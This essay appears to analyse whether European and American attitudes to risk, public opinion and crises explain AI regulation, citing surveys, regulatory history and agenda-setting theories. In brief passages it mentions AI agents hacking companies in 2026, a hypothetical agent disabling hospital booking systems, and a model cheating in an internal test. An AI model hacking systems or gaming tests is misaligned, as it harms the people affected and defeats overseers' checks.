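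People within one country differ far more than countries do. Differences between countries account for only 9% of the variation in individual scores. Some of the other 91% is noise, because people don't always give the same answer when asked twice. Falk and colleagues cite evidence that repeated answers correlate at about 0.6. If 40% of the variation is therefore noise, differences between countries account for 15% of the rest, which is still small.

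American women score 0.38 lower than American men of the same age and self-rated maths ability, a bigger gap than the one across the Atlantic. In Germany the gap between women and men is only 0.07.

The national differences are still real. For 78% of country pairs, the difference in average risk preference is too large to be due to chance. *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, a summary of newer research by Becker and colleagues covering 116 countries, reports that countries rank in roughly the same order across different surveys. But age may explain part of the European average. Willingness to take risks usually falls as people grow older, and the median age is about 45 in the EU and 39 in the United States. The differences between countries may also be shrinking. Using data on the same 80,000 people, Kotschy found that national preferences are more alike among younger generations.

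A gap of 0.26 standard deviations also seems too small to do much economic damage. Within countries, a person whose willingness to take risks is one standard deviation higher is about 2.6 percentage points more likely to own a business. If this relationship were causal, raising Western Europeans to the level of Americans, Canadians and Australians would add about 0.7 percentage points to the share of business owners. Risk preference might matter more among the few people who found or fund technology companies, but a sample of about 1,000 people per country would include hardly any of them. Falk and colleagues do find more entrepreneurial activity in countries where people are more willing to take risks.

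Willingness to take risks does not guarantee technological success either. Average willingness is often lower in richer countries, and sub-Saharan Africa has the highest score in the table. In *Patience, Risk-Taking, and Human Capital Investment across Countries*, Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues link a greater taste for risk to weaker school results, and patience to better ones. Western Europeans are among the most patient people in the survey. The clearest cultural divide may be between Western and non-Western countries rather than between Europe and America. In *All over the map*, l’Haridon and Vieider (2019) studied 2,939 people in 30 countries and found systematic differences between Western and non-Western countries.

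### Gains, losses and Chinese investors

Whether people avoid risk also depends on whether they stand to gain or lose. Rieger, Wang and Hens (2015), in *Risk Preferences Around the World*, surveyed people in 53 countries, mostly students. In every country, participants on average avoided risk when they could gain and sought it when they could lose. Someone who prefers a certain €150 to an even chance of winning €300 may well prefer an even chance of losing €300 to a certain loss of €150.

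People who feel they are losing tend to gamble, which complicates the idea that European governments postponed AI rules out of caution. A minister who believes that Europe is losing the AI race might gamble by postponing safeguards, with the risk falling on job applicants, for example. This is only a possibility, because governments may not behave like individuals in a survey. Still, fear of falling behind could lead to either careful or reckless policy.

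Risk aversion in the 53 countries varied with economic conditions and culture, and not always as stereotypes suggest. In studies from the late 1990s, the psychologists Christopher Hsee and Elke Weber found that Chinese students were more willing than American students to take financial risks, although participants from both countries had predicted the opposite. The Chinese students were not more willing to take risks in medical or academic decisions, which suggests that the difference was about money rather than character.

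Hsee and Weber proposed a "cushion" explanation, that Chinese participants had less to fear from a loss because they could count on relatives and friends to help. These participants tended to judge the same investments as less risky, and once the researchers allowed for this, most of the national difference disappeared. If the same is true of Europe, a stronger safety net or a gentler bankruptcy law might make people bolder without changing their attitude to risk. However, the studies were of students at a few universities in the 1990s, so the findings may not apply to Chinese investors today.

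### What "uncertainty avoidance" measures

Unlike a lottery with a 50% chance, most decisions about AI involve unknown odds. Nobody knows, for example, how likely a new model is to help someone attack a power grid. A person who happily bets at known odds may refuse to bet at unknown ones, so people who write about European caution often cite a different measure, the "uncertainty avoidance" index of the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede.

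Hofstede built the uncertainty avoidance index from surveys of IBM employees between 1967 and 1973, and later added other countries. It is meant to measure how threatened people in a culture feel by unclear or unfamiliar situations. Greece has the highest score at 112, followed by Portugal at 104. France scores 86 and Germany 65, compared with 46 for the United States, 35 for Britain and 30 for China. But Sweden scores 29 and Denmark 23, so the index does not support the popular claim that Europeans as a whole avoid risk more than others.

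The survey questions behind the index have little to do with gambling. Falk and colleagues list four:

- how often the respondent feels nervous or tense;
- how healthy the respondent feels;
- whether someone can be a good manager without having a precise answer to every question from staff;
- whether employees should keep to a company's rules even when breaking them would serve the company.

None of these questions is about taking risks. Hofstede warned against confusing uncertainty avoidance with risk avoidance. A person who hates ambiguity may take a familiar risk, such as driving fast, or start a fight rather than wait to see whether an opponent will attack. In the Global Preference Survey, people in countries with high uncertainty avoidance scores tend to be less willing to take risks, but the correlation is only −0.38, so one ranking explains about 14% of the variation in the other.

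The index has other weaknesses. IBM's staff were better educated than most of their compatriots and worked for a company with a strong culture. Brendan McSweeney, a British management scholar, pointed out in 2002 that only six countries had supplied more than 1,000 respondents, while Pakistan's two surveys had 37 and 70. He also objected to treating every nation as a single culture. China was not in the original IBM results, and its score is a later estimate. A respondent who was 30 in 1970 is now well past retirement, so the original data mostly describe an earlier generation of office workers.

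Even a perfect index would not give clear predictions about AI oversight. People who dislike ambiguity might want detailed rules as soon as possible so that everyone knows what to expect, which would speed up oversight. They might just as easily want officials to wait until the standards are complete, which would delay it.

### When Europe became stricter than the United States

Caution does not seem to be a fixed European trait, because European regulators have not always been stricter than American ones. David Vogel, an American political scientist, argued in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) that American rules on health, safety and the environment were generally tougher from about 1960 to the mid-1980s. For instance, American officials banned the sweetener cyclamate in 1969 on the basis of animal tests, and the United States stopped using ozone-damaging gases in most spray cans years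 before most of Europe did.

According to Vogel, Europe overtook the United States as the stricter regulator around 1990. Europe banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, restricted genetically modified crops and, in 2006, required companies to supply safety data on thousands of chemicals already on the market. The United States adopted few comparable measures. Congress had passed major environmental laws with support from both parties for two decades, but it largely stopped doing so after the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990.

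Vogel names three causes:

- Public pressure for stricter rules grew in Europe and weakened in the United States. Food scandals such as mad cow disease damaged Europeans' trust in their authorities.
- The officials in power wanted different things. Environmental policy divided American parties, and Republicans turned against new regulation, while governments and the European Parliament often supported it.
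- The two sides adopted different tests for deciding when a danger justified action. In 1980 the US Supreme Court struck down a stricter limit on benzene, a chemical that causes cancer, because the agency had not shown that workers faced a significant risk. European leaders went the other way and wrote the precautionary principle into the Maastricht Treaty in 1992, as a basis for environmental policy.

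Opinion polls and lottery questions would miss much of this. The court's 1980 decision changed what American regulators had to prove, even though judges had not become more willing to take risks. Vogel's explanation is therefore political, and its advantage over a cultural explanation is that politics can change within a decade.

The weak point is the choice of cases. Hormones, genetically modified crops and chemicals became famous partly because Europe and the United States disagreed about them. An author who looks mainly at well-known disputes will find a wide gap and overlook risks that both sides regulate in the same way.

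### A random sample of 100 risks

James Hammitt, Jonathan Wiener and colleagues tried to remove this bias in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005). They compiled a list of almost 3,000 risks to health, safety and the environment and drew 100 at random. For each risk and each year from 1970 to 2004, they recorded whether European rules were stricter, American rules were stricter, or neither was.

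Averaged over all the risks, the two sides did not differ significantly. There was a modest shift towards stricter European rules from about 1990, which weakly supports Vogel. But the most common pattern was no change over the 35 years, with one side stricter throughout for some risks and the two sides equal throughout for others.

This method has its own bias because it gives every risk equal weight, whether it is a rare industrial hazard or genetically modified food. If European regulators are stricter mainly on the questions that voters care about, a random sample will make the difference look smaller. Vogel may therefore be right about the most politically charged risks, while the quantitative study is right about regulation as a whole. Vogel's sample may be more relevant to AI, which is among the most politically charged technologies.

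*The Reality of Precaution* (2011), which Wiener and Hammitt edited with Michael Rogers and Peter Sand, added detailed case studies and found that both sides were selective about which risks they guarded against. Europe was more cautious about genetically modified crops, hormones in beef and climate change, while the United States was more cautious about new medicines, fine particles in the air and the danger of spreading mad cow disease through donated blood. The American authorities set an annual limit for fine particles of 15 micrograms per cubic metre in 1997, and the EU adopted its first limit, of 25 micrograms, in 2008.

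AI policy is selective in the same way. The United States has no federal law on software that ranks job applicants, but since October 2022 it has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, largely because of what the Chinese military might do with them. That is in effect a precautionary policy. The AI Act imposes many duties on makers of hiring tools but exempts military AI. A researcher comparing American and European caution about AI could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they counted the risk from Chinese military AI.

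### Whether the measures predict AI policy

National attitudes to risk can't by themselves explain recent reversals in AI policy, because they change much more slowly. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and postponed a large part of it two years later, with the same population and many of the same governments. American policy went from Biden's reporting requirements to Trump's hands-off approach within a day.

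Vogel's causes explain this better, because officials' preferences can change that fast. They fit both the passage of the AI Act and the postponement, which came after European leaders had made competitiveness a priority. But an explanation that fits both outcomes is hard to prove wrong. Using it to make a forecast would require knowing in advance which officials will be in charge and how hard the public will press them.

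Comparing countries is a fairer test of the cultural explanation. The next table lists Hofstede's scores beside what each government has done about AI.

| Country | Uncertainty avoidance | AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 23 | Had named both types of AI Act authority by June 2026 |
| China | 30 | Binding rules on generative AI since 2023 |
| Britain | 35 | No general AI law |
| United States | 46 | No general federal AI law |
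| Germany | 65 | Challenged strict duties for foundation models in 2023 |
| Italy | 75 | Challenged the same duties; had named both types of authority by June 2026 |
| South Korea | 85 | General AI law with modest fines, in force since January 2026 |
| France | 86 | Challenged strict duties for foundation models in 2023 |
| Japan | 92 | General AI law of 2025, without penalties |
| Greece | 112 | Had named neither type of authority by June 2026 |

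Japan and South Korea have similar scores but chose different laws. China and Britain also have similar scores, but their AI policies have little in common. These countries differ in so many other ways that comparing them shows little. The EU's member states are a better test because they have to apply the same AI Act and have had the same deadlines, while their scores range from 23 to 112.

The delays in naming authorities slightly support the cultural explanation. All six countries that had named neither type by June 2026 score 60 or more. But so do 21 of the 27 member states, if Cyprus, which has no score, resembles Greece. Six countries picked at random would all come from that group about 18% of the time. Italy and Hungary, which score 75 and 82, had finished naming theirs, so a country with a high score could still meet the deadline. At most, these figures suggest that some administrations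 that dislike ambiguity work slowly.

A dislike of uncertainty explains the 2023 dispute over foundation models less well. France, Germany and Italy all score higher than the United States on uncertainty avoidance, yet their governments challenged the strict duties Parliament proposed instead of defending them. France and Germany had AI companies of their own to protect, which is a simpler explanation for their position.

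Individual authorities can also differ under the same law. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country. No other national authority in the EU did this, though all of them enforced the same GDPR and Italy's uncertainty avoidance score is unremarkable for an EU member. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI told users more about how it used their data and made it easier for them to object. The Italian officials took a considerable risk in order to be precautionary, because they acted first, on incomplete evidence and against a popular product.

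## What the public thinks about AI, and whether it moves governments

Lottery questions measure attitudes to risk in general, but pollsters have also asked people directly about AI. In their polls, Americans are as worried as the most worried Europeans, and more worried than most Europeans. This doesn't fit the common picture of Europe as fearful and America as bold.

Polls on AI often mix worry about AI, support for stricter rules, trust in the rule-makers, and salience, which is how much attention people give the issue at a given time. The first three need not go together, and none of them measures salience. For example, a voter in Athens may worry about AI, want stricter rules for it, doubt that the Greek government can write them, and still choose a party because of its pension policy.

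### Americans worry more than Germans

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) is one of the broadest comparisons. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, along with separate American samples of 3,605 and 5,023. Pew asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. It also asked how much they trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. The trust columns give the percentage with "a lot of" or "some" trust.

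| | More concerned | More excited | Trust own country | Trust EU | Trust US | Trust China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 10 | 44 | 43 | 44 | 13 |
| Italy | 50 | 12 | 37 | 42 | 32 | 33 |
| Greece | 47 | 10 | 22 | 38 | 37 | 34 |
| Britain | 39 | 13 | 57 | 56 | 37 | 24 |
| Spain | 39 | 19 | 55 | 61 | 34 | 31 |
| Poland | 37 | 15 | 53 | 44 | 37 | 13 |
| France | 35 | 15 | 47 | 47 | 21 | 17 |
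| Netherlands | 34 | 16 | 68 | 68 | 35 | 25 |
| Hungary | 33 | 18 | 56 | 56 | 56 | 43 |
| Sweden | 31 | 22 | 55 | 54 | 25 | 15 |
| Germany | 29 | 17 | 70 | 71 | 33 | 23 |
| Median of 25 countries | 34 | 16 | 55 | 53 | 37 | 27 |

Americans and Italians were the most worried of the 25 publics. Germans were the least worried of the ten European publics, 21 points below Americans, although Germany scores higher than the United States on Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance index.

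Part of the gap could arise because Pew interviewed Europeans by phone and most Americans online, and people tend to give more negative answers online than to an interviewer. But YouGov, which polls online panels, found a similar divide in nine Western countries in August 2025. In its *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, 25–28% of people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia expect AI's benefits to outweigh its drawbacks, compared with 42% in Denmark and 49% in Spain.

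The two surveys differ on Italy, which YouGov places among the more positive countries. Pew found that 58% of Italians aged 50 or over were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 34% of those under 35. A phone survey like Pew's reaches more older people who rarely go online, which may explain some of the difference between the surveys.

A survey of nearly 14,000 people by the pollster Mandate also found more pessimism in English-speaking countries. According to Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons say AI is already bad for society, against 35% in continental Europe. The article suggests that Americans are more pessimistic because they have already seen large data centres near their homes and layoffs that companies attribute to AI. This is plausible for the United States but less so for Britain, where people are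 almost as pessimistic despite having far fewer data centres.

American worry about AI grew mostly before the incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents hacked companies. The share of Americans who are mainly concerned about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and was still 52% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The share who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose later, reaching 55% in March 2026, 11 points more than a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

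By late September, after the incidents, this figure was 53%, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The incidents therefore seem to have had little effect on what Americans expect from AI in their own lives, though they may have changed how people think about its more distant dangers. Quinnipiac polled only Americans, so Europeans may have reacted differently.

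### How hopeful Chinese respondents are

Pew's survey did not include China, but the polling company Ipsos covered it in its 2024 AI Monitor. In that survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of American and 36% of Dutch respondents. Stanford HAI reports that 52% of respondents across the 30 countries in the 2025 edition said AI products made them nervous.

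The Chinese figure is probably too high. Ipsos recruits respondents online and warns that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and affluent than the population. People who spend more time online tend to like AI more. In Greece, for example, Pew found that 20% of people who are online almost constantly were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 52% of those online less often. The Ipsos poll therefore misses many people in China who are likely to be sceptical, such as elderly farmers.

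Respondents may also be careful about what they tell a stranger in a country that punishes dissent. Researchers measure this caution with a "list experiment". Half the respondents see three harmless statements, and the other half see the same three plus "I support the Communist Party". Each person reports only how many they agree with, so nobody reveals an opinion of the party. If the averages are 1.5 and 2.1, the difference of 0.6 means that about 60% support it. In a 2024 study, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found that more than 90% of Chinese respondents expressed support for the party when asked directly, but the estimate from list experiments was only 50–70%.

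People can discuss AI much more safely than the party, although the government promotes AI heavily and some people may keep their doubts to themselves. If caution inflated the Ipsos figure by 30 points, about the middle of the range in that study, the true figure would be 53%, still well above the American one. Low worry is also common in Asian democracies, where people can criticise the government freely. Only 16% of South Koreans and 28% of Japanese told Pew that they were mainly concerned about AI. Chinese people are probably more hopeful than Americans or Europeans, but by an unknown amount.

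### Support for rules

Most Europeans and Americans want tighter control of AI, but the size of the majority depends on the question. In an older survey of more than 13,000 people in eleven countries, 91% of Europeans and Americans agreed that AI "requires careful management" (Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues, *Preliminary Survey Results*). Few people would disagree with such a general statement, so we can learn little from this result about which rules they would accept.

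Questions that mention a drawback or offer an alternative are more informative. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less when both answers were offered. Support for more regulation had risen six points since December 2025 and included 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans.

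In the EU, 69% of people favour greater control of AI and 74% want support for European companies developing European-owned AI tools, according to The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools*. These wishes are compatible, and many voters don't seem to accept some politicians' claim that Europe has to choose between regulation and competitiveness.

Demand for rules is also broad outside the West. In the winter of 2024–25, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people online in 47 countries for a study by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. About 70% thought AI needed regulation, and 43% thought existing laws were adequate.

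Europeans and Americans thus give similar answers, but "more regulation" means something different in each place. A German who asks for more already has the AI Act, while an American might be satisfied with much less than the Act.

### Whom people trust to regulate AI

The EU is more trusted to regulate AI than the United States or China. Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, a median of 53% of people trust the EU to do so, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Across the nine EU members in the survey, the medians are 54%, 34% and 25%. Americans trust the EU to regulate AI about as much as they trust the United States.

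Hardly any of the AI Act applied when Pew did the interviews in early 2025, so people were mostly judging the EU's reputation. Their answers are therefore not strong evidence that the EU regulates AI well. In Poland, 61% of people who like the EU trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17% of those who don't. Supporters of right-wing populist parties were also more sceptical. In Germany, 43% of people with a favourable view of the AfD trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78% of those with an unfavourable view.

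Trust in the United States may have fallen since then, because it follows general opinion of the country in the same way. Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (2026) reports that across 20 countries, views of the United States have become more negative and views of China more positive.

National governments supervise most high-risk systems, so trust in them matters as well. Greeks, Italians and Spaniards trust the EU to regulate AI more than they trust their own country, while Poles trust their own country more. Only 22% of Greeks trust Greece to regulate AI effectively. Their government's delay in naming AI Act authorities has since given them some reason for doubt.

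People who worry about AI also tend to trust their country less to regulate it. Among Greeks who are mainly excited about AI, 51% trust their country to regulate it, compared with 16% of those who are mainly concerned. People who dislike AI may doubt that anyone can control it, but distrust of the authorities may also make people worry more about AI. If so, weak oversight would contribute to public fear, and visible enforcement might reduce it.

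### Whether anyone votes on it

AI is a low priority for most voters, even though many sound alarmed when a pollster brings it up. In August 2026, Ipsos (2026) asked 1,215 Americans to name the country's most important problem. The economy came first with 22%, then threats to democracy with 13% and corruption with 11%. AI has no category of its own in the results, and even if everyone in the "other" group had meant AI, it would have reached only 7%. But some people who chose the economy may have been thinking of jobs lost to AI.

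The same contrast appears in questions about human extinction. When Quinnipiac asked Americans about AI alone, 73% expressed concern about human survival. A year earlier, YouGov had offered people a list of possible causes of extinction. Depending on the country, 9–16% put AI or robots among their top three, while 53–65% chose nuclear war.

Many continental Europeans are undecided about AI. In Mandate's survey, between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know whether AI was good or bad. Social Europe calls AI a "low-salience but high-intensity issue", meaning that few people vote on it, but those who care about it care a lot.

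AI may be growing in importance as a political issue in the United States. Navigator Research found that Americans increasingly want the president and Congress to make it a priority, although inflation and the economy still rank higher.

### When opinion moves policy

Public worry about AI and support for regulating it have not been enough to produce a federal AI law in the United States. In October 2026, Reuters and Ipsos found that 80% of Democratic voters and 61% of Republican voters supported stricter government regulation of AI. More than half of voters thought that neither the Trump administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough, according to *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞. Trump had announced that several developers would follow voluntary safety principles, including independent audits, but the agreements set no consequences for breaking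 them.

In the United States, Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro compared 357 shifts in public opinion between 1935 and 1979 with changes in policy. Where policy also changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, and more reliably on prominent issues. But policy often did not change at all. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page later studied 1,779 policy changes proposed from 1981 to 2002 and found that those with 80% support were adopted only about 43% of the time. In the American system, a minority of senators or a president who opposes a bill can usually stop it.

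Gilens and Page also concluded, after accounting for what affluent people and organised interests wanted, that ordinary Americans had almost no influence. Other scholars dispute this because middle-income and affluent Americans agree on most questions, so it is hard to tell whose wishes counted. The finding about inaction doesn't depend on that dispute.

How much attention voters pay to an issue helps explain which majorities get their way. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared political battles over corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan. Business usually won when few voters paid attention, because politicians relied on its expertise and had little to gain by opposing it. When an issue became prominent, politicians had to think about voters, and lobbying became less effective.

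The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act fit this account fairly well. Few voters know what a high-risk system is or when the rules for it apply, and lawmakers postponed those rules as business groups had asked. They also added a ban on AI-made sexual images without consent, which is much easier to explain to the public. The fit is imperfect because late standards were another reason for the postponement, and the AI Office gained powers that hardly any voter had heard of.

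On this theory, an accident would speed up oversight mainly by making AI safety matter more to voters. An 86% majority already supports safety standards, so an accident could hardly add much support, but it could lead more of those people to base their vote on the issue.

Elections matter for the same reason. Observers didn't expect Congress to pass an AI law before the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026. That month, 56% of registered voters disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and 26% approved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The president's party may still lose few seats over this if most of those voters choose a candidate for other reasons. The link between public opinion on AI and elections is weaker still in the EU, because voters won't elect a new European Parliament until 2029 and the ministers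 in the Council answer to national electorates that mostly judge them on domestic issues.

Organised groups can keep attention on an issue between elections, but they don't all want the same thing. A rule that costs an AI company hundreds of millions gives it a strong reason to lobby, while the benefit to each citizen is small and uncertain. In August 2025, American technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political funds with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who want strict AI rules. Consumer groups and unions have far less money, but a scandal that brings voters to their side can help them a lot.

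Public opinion can also limit what governments do without setting their agenda. In 1961 the political scientist V.O. Key compared it to a system of dikes that channel government action or fix the limits within which officials can choose. The US Senate may have met such a limit in 2025, when it almost unanimously rejected the ten-year block on state AI laws. Public support for regulation made the block hard to defend. But many state politicians of both parties also opposed it because they wanted to keep their powers, so the vote can't be credited to public opinion alone.

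*Degrees of Democracy* (2010), by Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, compares the public to a thermostat. People ask for more government action when they think there is too little, and for less once they have got it. This could be one reason why Americans and Britons, who have no general AI law, are more negative about AI than most people in the EU. But this explanation requires voters to know roughly what the law does, which is doubtful for something as technical as the AI Act. It also can't explain why Indians, who had no such law either, were among the least worried people in Pew's survey.

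European leaders have so far stayed well within any such limit. They have weakened the AI Act but have not tried to repeal it, so nobody knows how voters would react to an attempt.

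## When crises change policy: theories, counts and models

Most voters already want stricter rules for AI but rarely base their vote on the subject, so a shock might speed up oversight by making them pay attention. Political scientists have good theories of how this happens, but the evidence from large samples is much weaker. A model of competing AI developers also suggests that an accident alone might not slow them down.

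### From an accident to a law

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, interviewed officials, lobbyists and researchers in Washington in the late 1970s. He concluded that policymaking has three largely independent "streams". In the problem stream, people decide which conditions need attention. In the policy stream, specialists draft proposals, often years before anyone powerful wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. Major change becomes likely when the three meet, in a short period Kingdon called a policy window.

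Suppose an AI agent disables the booking systems of hospitals in several European countries. On Kingdon's account, a law might follow in these steps:

1. Patients miss operations, journalists report it, and ministers have to respond.
2. Investigators trace the failure to the agent and to a gap in the rules.
3. Campaigners or officials bring out a proposal they already had, such as compulsory security tests for agents, and argue that it would have prevented the failure.
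4. A minister or commissioner adopts the proposal while voters are still watching.
5. Parliament and the governments agree on it before their attention moves elsewhere.

The process can fail at any step. If the investigators blame an old server, the proposal no longer has a problem to solve. If nobody has a draft, officials may spend the whole window writing one.

This is an argument for preparing early. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development (an "Off Switch") before there is the political will to use them. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, are more concerned that if experts on AI's present harms quarrel in public with experts on its future dangers, policymakers may treat both as interest groups and listen to neither.

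Kingdon loosely defined the push that opens a policy window. According to *During Disaster* (2021), he included disasters, powerful symbols and even a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland (2018) considers this too broad. He defines a focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or revealing of a greater danger. It hurts a particular place or group, and the public learns of it at about the same time as officials do, which leaves companies and ministries little chance to prepare a reassuring explanation.

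Many AI harms don't fit this definition. A biased CV-ranking tool harms applicants gradually and out of sight. A developer that catches its model cheating in an internal test may know about it weeks before anyone else.

Visible damage also helps a crisis change policy. Birkland's *After Disaster* compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. Outrage over the Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress, while the Three Mile Island reactor accident, whose effects were less tangible, led to less change in a field that was already polarised. The damage from an AI agent that steals passwords is even less visible than that from a reactor accident.

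### Long calm, sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones offered a different explanation of sudden change in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). Most of the time, a small circle of specialists runs a policy and outsiders find it too dull or technical to question. Complaints meet resistance and produce small adjustments. But if critics change how people see the subject, they can take it to another committee, court or level of government. New participants attract more attention, which attracts more participants, and a policy that barely moved for decades may change within a few years.

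Their history of American nuclear power shows that press coverage and congressional hearings had become critical of the technology years before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. People can therefore credit an accident with a change that was already under way.

According to this theory, political systems in which many bodies must agree should have long periods of stability and occasional large changes. The EU is an obvious candidate for this pattern, which would make its long delays normal.

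### How the EU "fails forward"

Jean Monnet, one of the EU's founders, predicted that Europe would be "forged in crises". Researchers have tested this idea repeatedly (Anghel and Jones, 2022). *Failing Forward* (Jones, Kelemen and Meunier, 2016), a study of the euro crisis, offers one influential version of it.

They describe a cycle in which governments with different interests agree only on what the most reluctant will accept, so they create an incomplete institution, such as a common currency without a common banking supervisor. The gap contributes to a crisis. Undoing the institution would be very disruptive, so governments add another piece, again the smallest they can agree on, which leaves a gap that contributes to the next crisis. In an article on the pandemic, Jones and colleagues saw the same pattern. The EU responded poorly at first, then agreed on a common response that did more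 than critics expected and less than supporters wanted.

The AI Act's split between the AI Office and national authorities looks like such a compromise. If an accident exposed its weaknesses, this theory would predict a few more powers for the AI Office rather than a new European regulator with a large staff.

But the theory may not transfer well to AI. Governments in the euro crisis faced the collapse of their currency if they did nothing, whereas the EU would carry on as before if they ignored most AI accidents. *Failing outward* describes another course the cycle can take, in which a powerful country gets around a deadlock by acting through a body outside the EU, as Germany did with the eurozone's rescue fund. For AI, the country with the resource that everyone needs is the United States, which isn't an EU member.

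### Disasters in 85 countries

Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, studied 85 countries and found no link between how severe a country's disasters were and how much it reformed. If crises generally led to reform, countries with worse disasters should have reformed more.

Under a United Nations agreement, governments had rated their own progress on 22 activities for reducing disaster risk, such as early warning, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers measured how much each country's average rose between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015. They compared this with the floods, storms, earthquakes and other natural hazards of 2007–2011, counting events, deaths, people affected and economic losses. Their database contained 10,976 events going back to 1970, but they used those from before 2007 only to establish what was normal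 for each country.

Progress was common, with 63 countries reporting an improvement. But countries that had suffered unusually many or severe disasters improved no more than the others, and if anything slightly less. The result held when the researchers allowed for national income, starting scores and the type of hazard.

Individual countries differed widely. Chile's economic losses were 5.5 times its 30-year average, and its score rose by 0.85 points, the second-largest increase. Japan's losses, which included those from the 2011 tsunami, were 3.4 times its average, and its score didn't change.

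There are several reasons why the study could have missed real effects:

- Officials rated their own countries. Those who had just watched a warning system fail may have become stricter judges, which would hide an improvement.
- A country that suffered a flood in 2007 and reformed by 2009 would have raised its starting score, so its reform would look smaller.
- The scores cover national disaster policy as a whole. Japan's creation of a new nuclear regulator in 2012 would hardly affect them, and neither would an EU law on floods.

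AI accidents also differ from earthquakes because they can usually be blamed on a company. Lawmakers can regulate that company, but it can lobby against them. The study is therefore good evidence against a general rule that disasters produce reform, but it can't rule out that some do.

### What famous crises leave out

*Policy Shock* (2017) seems to suggest the opposite, because regulation changed after a crisis in most of its ten case studies on offshore oil, nuclear power and finance in the United States, Europe and Japan. But in the concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) explain that they chose cases in which some change typically followed, because they wanted to know how it happened rather than test whether crises cause reform. As counterexamples, they note that American mass shootings may have produced little new regulation, and that the United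 States adopted its 1990 acid rain programme without a preceding crisis.

An example with invented numbers shows why such a selection can mislead. Of 1,000 policy areas, 200 suffer a crisis over five years, and 30 of those 200 get a major reform. Historians and journalists remember 25 of the crises, mostly those that led to a law, because a law gives them an ending to write about.

| | Areas of policy | Major reform | Share reformed |
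|---|---|---|---|
| Famous crises | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| All crises | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| No crisis | 800 | 96 | 12% |

In this imaginary world, a crisis raises the chance of reform from 12% to 15%, but someone who studied only the famous crises would conclude that a crisis leads to reform four times out of five. The effect in the real world could be much larger than three percentage points, since famous crises are often worse than forgotten ones and may have more political effect for that reason. To measure it, researchers need to count the crises that weren't followed by reform and the reforms that happened without a crisis.

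There have already been many little-known AI incidents. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) compares 480 of them, from 2020 to 2026, with the AI Act, the GDPR and an American risk framework, and concludes that the same incidents tend to escape several sets of rules at once. Many happened before the AI Act applied, so they can't show that its enforcement failed. There have been far fewer reforms than incidents, but some incidents did have an effect. Stix and Maas credit high-profile incidents with helping to bring about an American state law on AI in job interviews and the pushback against an algorithm for British visa applications.

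Even when a crisis produces a law, it may be a bad one. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law* argues that American lawmakers respond to financial crises with ready-made solutions that often fit the problem poorly and are hard to repeal. Kingdon's ready proposals have this drawback because people write them before they know what will go wrong. The EU may have the opposite problem, that its laws are too easy to change, given how quickly it postponed much of the AI Act.

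Advocates of AI safety disagree about how much to rely on shocks. *On using crises to shift political will for AI* advises them to publicise the incidents that best support their preferred policies, arguing that nothing else will work as well. Leicht's *Against Wake-Up Calls* warns that a shock can produce the wrong response. France reacted to the German threat in the 1930s by strengthening the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications designed for the previous war, and in 1940 the German army went around it. Both views fit the theories, since a policy window can help a bad proposal as much as a good one. *Policy Shock* recommends permanent expert bodies to investigate crises, as air accident investigators do, so that lawmakers know what caused a crisis before they decide how to respond.

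### Why a warning shot might not slow a race

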